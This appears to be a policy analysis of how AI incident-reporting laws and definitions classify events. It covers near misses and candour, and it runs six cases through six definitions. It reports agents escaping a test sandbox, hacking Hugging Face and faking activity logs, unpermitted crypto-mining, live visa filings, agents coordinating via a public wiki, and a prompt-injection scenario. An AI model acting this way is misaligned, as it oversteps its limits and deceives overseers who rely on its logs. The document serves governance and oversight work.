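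For a common fault in a widely used product, near-miss reports take a lot of effort and mainly provide slightly earlier warning. They are much more useful when the harm is rare and enormous. A model might help somebody make a biological weapon only once, and a law that requires a report only after the harm has occurred can't give any warning of it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act exist mainly to deal with catastrophic risks, so injury thresholds suit them less well than they would suit a law on ordinary product safety.

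### Near misses and candour

According to Hoefer, a 2026 paper by GovAI, an AI governance think tank, recommends extending reporting regimes for frontier AI to near misses and finding ways to encourage candid, early reports. Hoefer himself argues that near misses can reveal what nearly fails repeatedly, whereas an accident reveals what failed once.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts near misses as incidents. It lists uses for incident information that don't require anyone to have been harmed, such as discovering new risks and checking whether safeguards work. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses reporting arrangements partly by whether they cover near misses.

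Banks and airlines have tracked near misses for years. *Designing escalation criteria* describes how the Basel II rules treat them as data for managing a bank's operational risk, and how international aviation rules require no-blame investigations of them. For example, investigators look into why a plane nearly landed on an occupied runway even when nobody was hurt.

A near miss is harder to define in AI than in aviation, where two planes that pass too close together have broken a measurable minimum distance. A network filter that stops an agent from reaching an outside server might have prevented a disaster, or it might have blocked a font download. A developer running millions of tasks could have thousands of blocked attempts a day, and a duty to report all of them would be useless. Near-miss reporting would therefore need its own threshold, based on how bad the outcome could have been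 and how many safeguards were left. A developer could report minor blocked attempts as monthly totals and describe individually any case in which only one safeguard held.

Candour is a harder problem to solve. A good report explains what failed, who knew and which safeguards were inadequate. Hoefer points out that this information is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. A company that has had a near miss has a particular reason to keep quiet, because outsiders may never find out about it.

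California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws, but this doesn't protect developers from the state. New York's law requires DIGIT to consider passing reports to the attorney general, who can also seek penalties from large developers that break the law. If an engineer writes "we knew about this in March" in a report, it may therefore be read by someone who wants to punish the mistake as well as someone who wants to learn from it.

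Fear of exposing trade secrets can also discourage reports. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites the Biological Weapons Convention as a case where concerns about intellectual property contributed to under-reporting. It contrasts this with European aviation, where Regulation 376/2014 combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, requires officials to remove identifying details, and protects people who report honest mistakes.

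This model would need some changes for frontier AI. Removing names works in aviation because there are thousands of pilots and many airlines, but only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. Last summer, readers would have recognized both companies in a report that an unnamed developer's agents had broken into an unnamed company that hosts AI models. New York's annual report, due from 2028, is supposed to contain only "anonymized and aggregated" information about incidents. If DIGIT receives three reports in a year, it will have to choose between saying very little and making the companies easy to guess.

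*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests giving firms that voluntarily disclose near misses liability protection or regulatory credit for good faith. But a careless company could then shield evidence of its carelessness from claimants by reporting everything. A law could prevent this by protecting the report but not the facts in it. A claimant could not use the company's own account in court, but could still obtain the logs and question the engineers.

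The same work also proposes extending Article 73 to incidents of every kind, which goes too far because, under the OECD's definition, that would include the incident involving the eggs. The Bloomberg Government article describes a more practical proposal, which would make reports mandatory for deaths, infrastructure disruption and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, and voluntary for near misses and operational failures. However, companies may volunteer only the near misses that make their safeguards look good. Requiring reports of a few clear early events, such as the escape of a model's weights, would fix the worst of this problem without adding many reports.

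### Beyond the largest models

A near-miss rule in California or New York would still apply only to developers of frontier models. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that this leaves out much of the danger. They want the law to consider how autonomously a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has, since the computing power used in training is a poor indicator of any of these.

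Neither state law covers a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, even if someone gives it control of a factory. By early 2026, developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, many for finance and business. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

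Incidents are also harder to report when a model's weights are open. A company that runs a model on its own servers can search the logs for incidents, but a developer can't see what its model does once people have downloaded the weights, so a reporting duty on the developer achieves little. Matias and Zhang therefore want incident reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the businesses that deploy AI. The EU's AI Act already does part of this by requiring organisations that use a high-risk system to tell its provider and the authorities when they identify a serious incident.

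In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might come to pose significant catastrophic risk and that more legislation might then be needed.

The main objection to making every business that deploys AI report incidents is the burden. Unlike a frontier developer, a dentist who uses an AI agent to book appointments can't afford a compliance department. Regulators would also receive reports of the same fault from hundreds of businesses. In response, Matias and Zhang propose public infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, and standards for what a report contains. These would help businesses that want to report, but wouldn't do much about a criminal who releases a worm, since he wouldn't report it.

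Security law covers some of that gap. If the worm seriously disrupted a European hospital, the hospital would have to report the incident under NIS2, regardless of which model powered the worm or how much computing power was used to train that model. The authorities might still not learn that AI was involved, because the hospital may not know. Adding a question about suspected AI involvement to existing forms would be less of a burden than a new duty for every business, though the answer would often be a guess.

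Matias and Zhang also warn that reinforcement learning can give models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that nobody yet has a reliable way to minimise this. This concern also applies to frontier developers, because the only early warning in the California and New York definitions depends on a developer noticing that its own model has deceived it. The more successful the deception, the less likely it is to be reported.

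## Six events tested against six definitions

An event can be an incident under one definition but not another, and applying six definitions to six events shows how often this happens.

Three of the events are real. The agent model ROME mined cryptocurrency and opened connections to outside machines during its training. OpenAI's agents left a hacking test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face. A model that Anthropic was testing filed 20 visa applications on a live government website instead of a practice copy.

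The other three events are hypothetical. In the weight theft, an outsider logs in with a stolen password and copies the weights of a frontier model. The company notices four days later, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has used the copy.

In the hiring case, an employer in the EU uses software that scores job applications. After an update, the software gradually gives qualified women lower scores until it recommends only 25% of them for interview, compared with 40% of equally qualified men. No one intended this or broke into the system.

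In the last event, a scenario from the Japan AI Safety Institute, planted text makes a customer service assistant promise free returns, which paralyses the warehouse.

The table applies every definition to every event, even where the underlying law wouldn't apply to the organisation. For example, ROME's developers are not a US federal agency, and the hiring software is probably not a frontier model. A "yes" means the event meets the definition, which doesn't always oblige anyone to report it. "Unexpected" means the operator had not permitted the behaviour. Where nobody has published a risk tolerance, the table uses the organisation's reaction as evidence of one. ROME's developers met urgently, Anthropic cut off its internal evaluations from the live internet, and the company with the assistant suspended its AI.

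| Event | Japanese AI incident | US cybersecurity incident | Control incident | OECD AI incident | EU serious incident | California critical safety incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME's training | Yes: unsafe behaviour that nobody had permitted | Yes: breach of security policy | Yes: uninstructed actions outside the task | Unclear: is diverted computing power a harm to property? | No: no serious harm | No: no injury or known deception of the developer |
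| Hugging Face intrusion | Yes: a break-in that nobody had permitted | Yes: danger to confidentiality | Yes: uninstructed attack outside the test | Yes: financial loss to Hugging Face | Unclear: was the harm serious enough? | No, in the state's view: below the threshold |
| Live visa applications | Yes: real applications that nobody had permitted | Unclear: did they break a law or policy? | Yes: the model left the practice site | No: no reported harm | No: no serious harm | No: no injury or known deception of the developer |
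| Weight theft | No: the model did nothing | Yes: loss of confidentiality | No: no agent acted | No: theft is not development, use or malfunction | No: the model's performance did not change | No: no injury so far |
| Hiring system | Yes: unfair rejections that the employer had not permitted | No: no danger to information or systems | No: the software is not an agent | Yes: violation of rights | Yes: breach of EU equality law, if on a large scale | No: no injury or catastrophic risk |
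| Free-returns assistant | Yes: false promises that the company had not permitted | Yes: an attacker altered the company's data | No: an attacker gave the instruction | Yes: financial loss | Unclear: was the loss serious harm to property? | No: no injury, and far less than $1 billion in damage |

### Foreseeable but not permitted

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face intrusion and other incidents. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the attorney general considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices.

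The attack on Hugging Face was "unexpected" in the sense that OpenAI had not permitted it, however easy it was to foresee. OpenAI had told its models to hack only inside the test. If "unexpected" meant "unforeseeable", OpenAI could have avoided the AI incident label by carelessly letting a foreseeable attack happen.

Foreseeability may still matter a great deal in court because it bears on whether OpenAI took enough care. But a response team would be unwise to wait for a negligence ruling before deciding whether it has an incident.

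### Why California did not count the intrusion

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, also quotes a spokesperson for the office as saying the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

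KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons the law didn't apply. The intrusion did not kill or injure anyone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

The point about evaluations is doubtful, because SB 53's exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking.

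Some evidence also suggests that the law's deception clause, which requires no actual harm, applied. Mission Local reports that, according to METR's investigation, the agents faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. METR and Redwood Research published their findings in late August, after the hearing, so the state's answer on 10 August may not have taken them into account.

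The deception would also have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. One could argue that agents able to break out of a leading AI company and hide their tracks are much closer to being able to carry out a billion-dollar attack. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that these agents were only trying to get the answers to a test. The "no" in the table is the state's view, and a court might disagree.

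The clause is easy to overlook. A summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) defines a critical safety incident using only the three kinds of event that require harm.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the intrusion. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and the governor vetoed it. In August, a month after the attack, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

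### Why the EU's answer is unclear

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) concludes that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, also thinks the breach falls within the Act's framework.

They may well be right, but neither is a regulator, and the intrusion still has to fit one of the four harms in the Act. The best candidate is serious harm to property. Hugging Face had to spend money containing the attack and replacing credentials, but the Act sets no amount at which such a loss becomes serious. If the agents took personal data, the intrusion might also count as an infringement of fundamental rights. In July, KQED reported that it was still unclear whether they had taken customer or partner data.

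*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission has been questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, so an official answer may follow.

Because the OECD's definition sets no minimum for financial loss, it is easier to apply to Hugging Face but harder to apply to ROME. The mining used computing power that somebody had paid for, so a strict reader could count the waste as harm to property. But the developers had already set those machines aside for training, and if the agent didn't slow anything down, they may have lost almost nothing.

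### An attacker, or just a bad entry

The visa applications and the free-returns assistant get opposite results under two of the definitions. Hoefer writes that the visa case "looks a lot like" a control incident, since the model crossed from a practice environment into a live government process without anyone telling it to. The free-returns assistant can't have caused a control incident, because NIST, NSA and CISA count behaviour as instructed when it results from text an attacker planted.

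The control definition covers an event with no reported damage but excludes one that halted work at a warehouse. This is reasonable because the definition is meant to show what agents do without being instructed to.

Security staff would find the visa case harder to classify than the case of the attacker who changed the company's questions and answers, which plainly damaged the integrity of its data. The State Department said that nobody had compromised its systems, so the visa applications can be a cybersecurity incident only if they broke a law or policy. If Anthropic had a written security rule against sending test data to real government sites, the applications broke that rule. Otherwise, someone would have to show that they broke the law or the website's terms.

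A small change to the free-returns scenario shows how much the classification depends on the attacker. In the original, the attacker's hidden text instructs the assistant to promise free returns whenever a question leads it to that document. If an employee instead writes "all returns are free" in the document by mistake, the assistant repeats the company's own published policy, customers send back just as many parcels, and the warehouse is just as full.

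This is no longer a cybersecurity incident, because the employee had authority to edit the entry and put no system in danger. It is probably not an AI incident in the Japanese sense either, since the assistant did what the company wanted by answering from the company's own text. It is still an AI incident under the OECD's definition, because the use of an AI system led to a financial loss. Only a definition based on harm gives the same result for both versions, because the damage is the same.

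### The theft that only security law covers

Only the US security definition covers the weight theft. The EU definition does not, even though the weights of a frontier model are extremely valuable and losing control of them could easily be serious harm to property.

The Act doesn't define "incident", but draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) describes one as an unplanned deviation in how something performs. Copying a model doesn't change how it performs, so the theft of a copy doesn't qualify as an incident. This is another reason the EU's code of practice needs its separate category for cybersecurity breaches.

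The same reading would bring the Act closer to the Japanese definition, as both would then require something unplanned. A hiring system that its provider deliberately built to discriminate might not count as an "incident", though regulators could still act against it under other rules. The guidance is only a draft, and a court could read the term more broadly.

The label changes if somebody uses the stolen copy. If the theft happens on 1 March and a criminal uses the model to injure someone on 1 November, the event then meets California's definition. The developer has 15 days to report it after discovering this. A signatory to the EU's code would have had to report the theft in March.

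The OECD's definition would also cover the injury, because it came from the use of an AI system. The theft on its own is only a hazard.

### When one employer sees only thirty cases

The hiring system is the only event that clearly meets the EU's definition, and no security tool would have detected it. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's draft guidance gives almost exactly this example, a recruitment tool that discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity.

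The draft is narrower than the Act on fundamental rights. According to another law firm, A&O Shearman, the draft makes an infringement reportable only if the system significantly interferes with those rights on a large scale.

Scale is hard to judge from inside one company. Suppose 200 qualified women apply to the employer each year. At an interview rate of 25% instead of 40%, the software denies about 30 of them an interview. If 400 similar employers use it, the total is about 12,000 a year.

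The Act will require employers to tell the provider about serious incidents, but an employer that sees 30 cases may reasonably decide that this isn't "large scale" and tell nobody. If all 400 employers do the same, the provider never learns that the total is 12,000. Employers should therefore tell the provider about any suspected bias, even if they don't think it meets the legal test.

The legal duty to report doesn't apply until December 2027, so for now the hiring case can meet the EU's definition without the employer having to report it.

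### Events below every legal threshold

No event in the table meets California's definition, and ROME's mining, the visa applications and the weight theft also fail to meet the EU's. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, called it "no secret" that no frontier company had met the California law's thresholds when it passed.

The "wiki incident", as OpenAI calls it, is a real example outside the table. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that a swarm of its agents had written to several public websites, including a dormant German-language wiki, and used them as a message board. Hennis checked the incident against each of the four harms in the EU Act. Nobody died, no infrastructure failed, and no published account mentions a breach of fundamental rights. The remaining harm is to property, and some unwanted posts on a dormant wiki hardly count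 as serious harm. Hennis infers that the incident does not meet the Act's definition. This is not a regulator's ruling, but it is hard to see how a regulator could conclude otherwise.

OpenAI responded that its disclosure practices "need to expand" and that the industry has no clear standard for reporting misalignment. The law didn't require the company to report this kind of event.

An event can fall below the legal threshold and still be a valuable warning. Mission Local dates the hijacking of the German website to May, about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. A regulator who had heard about it then would have known that OpenAI's agents could reach the open internet and were coordinating there, but might not have done anything useful with this knowledge.

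SB 53 doesn't cover harmless posts. According to Mission Local, it also didn't cover the cases in which models from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to other organisations' production systems.

### Counts that cannot be compared

If an organisation had experienced all six events in one year, the number of incidents in its annual report would depend on the definition:

| Definition | Clear cases | Including unclear cases |
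|---|---|---|
| Japanese AI incident | 5 | 5 |
| US cybersecurity incident | 4 | 5 |
| Control incident | 3 | 3 |
| OECD AI incident | 3 | 4 |
| EU serious incident | 1 | 3 |
| California critical safety incident | 0 | 0 |

Three of the six events clearly meet the control definition and three clearly meet the OECD's, but only the Hugging Face intrusion clearly meets both.

Different definitions can also produce opposite trends. Suppose a company records 120 attacks on its AI systems that don't change how the systems behave, 50 cases of misbehaviour with no security breach, and 30 events that are both. Its security team counts 150 incidents and its AI team counts 80. The next year, pure attacks fall to 60, pure misbehaviour rises to 100, and the overlap stays at 30. The security team now counts 90 incidents, a fall of 40%, while the AI team counts 130, a rise of more than 60%.

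Both teams are right, and a newspaper could report either figure as the number of "AI incidents". Adding the two counts would include the 30 overlapping events twice.

The number of incidents also depends on what counts as one event. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports roughly 17,600 autonomous actions over four and a half days. Most people would call this one incident, but a database with one entry per participating agent would list 700. Anthropic's visa applications could similarly be counted as one incident or 20.

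*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Under SB 53, a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. If none of these cases did, and none met the deception clause, California could truthfully put the number of incidents at either more than 80 or zero, depending on whether it counted every loss of control or only those that meet SB 53's definition.

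One total can't be converted into another afterwards, because a total doesn't show which events were attacks or how many hurt somebody. An organisation can avoid this problem by recording a few facts about each event, such as whether the AI system acted, who permitted the action, whether an attacker was involved and what harm followed. Anyone can then recount the events under a different definition. Counts based on risk tolerance also require the limit in force at the time, because two companies can use the Japanese definition with very different limits.

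### One reporting clock starts and another does not

A company that first labels an event a cybersecurity incident may meet one deadline and never notice another. Suppose the company with the free-returns assistant is a large online marketplace in the EU and is therefore covered by NIS2. The assistant starts making its promises at 2 pm on Monday. At 6 pm, staff find the altered entry, realise that the disruption is significant and declare a cybersecurity incident. Under NIS2, the company then has until 6 pm on Tuesday to send an early warning and until 6 pm on Thursday to send a fuller notice.

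It meets both deadlines, restores a clean copy of the questions and closes the case. Nobody tells the model's developer, because nobody thinks of the event as an AI problem. If the developer has signed the EU's code, its model is in the class with systemic risk, and the company's losses amount to serious harm to property, the developer would owe a report too, but its deadline doesn't start until it knows about the incident. If it hears three weeks later and uses the full 15 days, its report is still on time, but the AI Office doesn't get it until day 36.

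The company had no duty under the AI Act to tell the developer sooner, because a customer service assistant isn't a high-risk system. In the Japan AI Safety Institute's version of the scenario where the response succeeds, the company shares the details with both of its AI suppliers, who then adjust the model's safety training and guardrails. Sharing the details would also have started the developer's reporting period within about a day. One line in the response plan saying "tell the model's supplier" would be enough to prompt the company to do this.

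Labeling an event only as an AI incident can also hide a security incident. Suppose the hiring software had become biased because an intruder altered its training data. If staff see only a bias problem, they might retrain the model on older data and never look for the intruder. The security team wouldn't know about the intrusion, so no security deadline would start, and the intruder could still be in the network.

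One event can also trigger separate reporting deadlines for different companies. OpenAI's agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in another vendor's software. Since 11 September 2026, the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* has required manufacturers of products with digital elements to report actively exploited vulnerabilities. If the same thing happened today, the vendor might have to file a report about the flaw, the victim one about the intrusion and the developer one about its model. Lawyers could dispute whether the vendor's duty applies when no human attacker is behind the exploit.

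*When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies work out in advance which notification rules apply to each of their AI systems, and lists the AI Act, NIS2, DORA and the GDPR (the EU's data protection law). This is good advice, but the paper defines an AI security incident as covering only compromises through AI-specific attacks. A company that used that definition to decide when to consult the list would consult it for the free-returns assistant but not for the hiring system, the one that clearly meets the AI Act's definition. Consulting the list for every serious event, whatever its first label, would be better.

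A company that still isn't sure can report anyway. OpenAI has done this at least once, according to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026). An unnecessary report takes some staff time and lawyers' fees, but missing a deadline is usually much worse.
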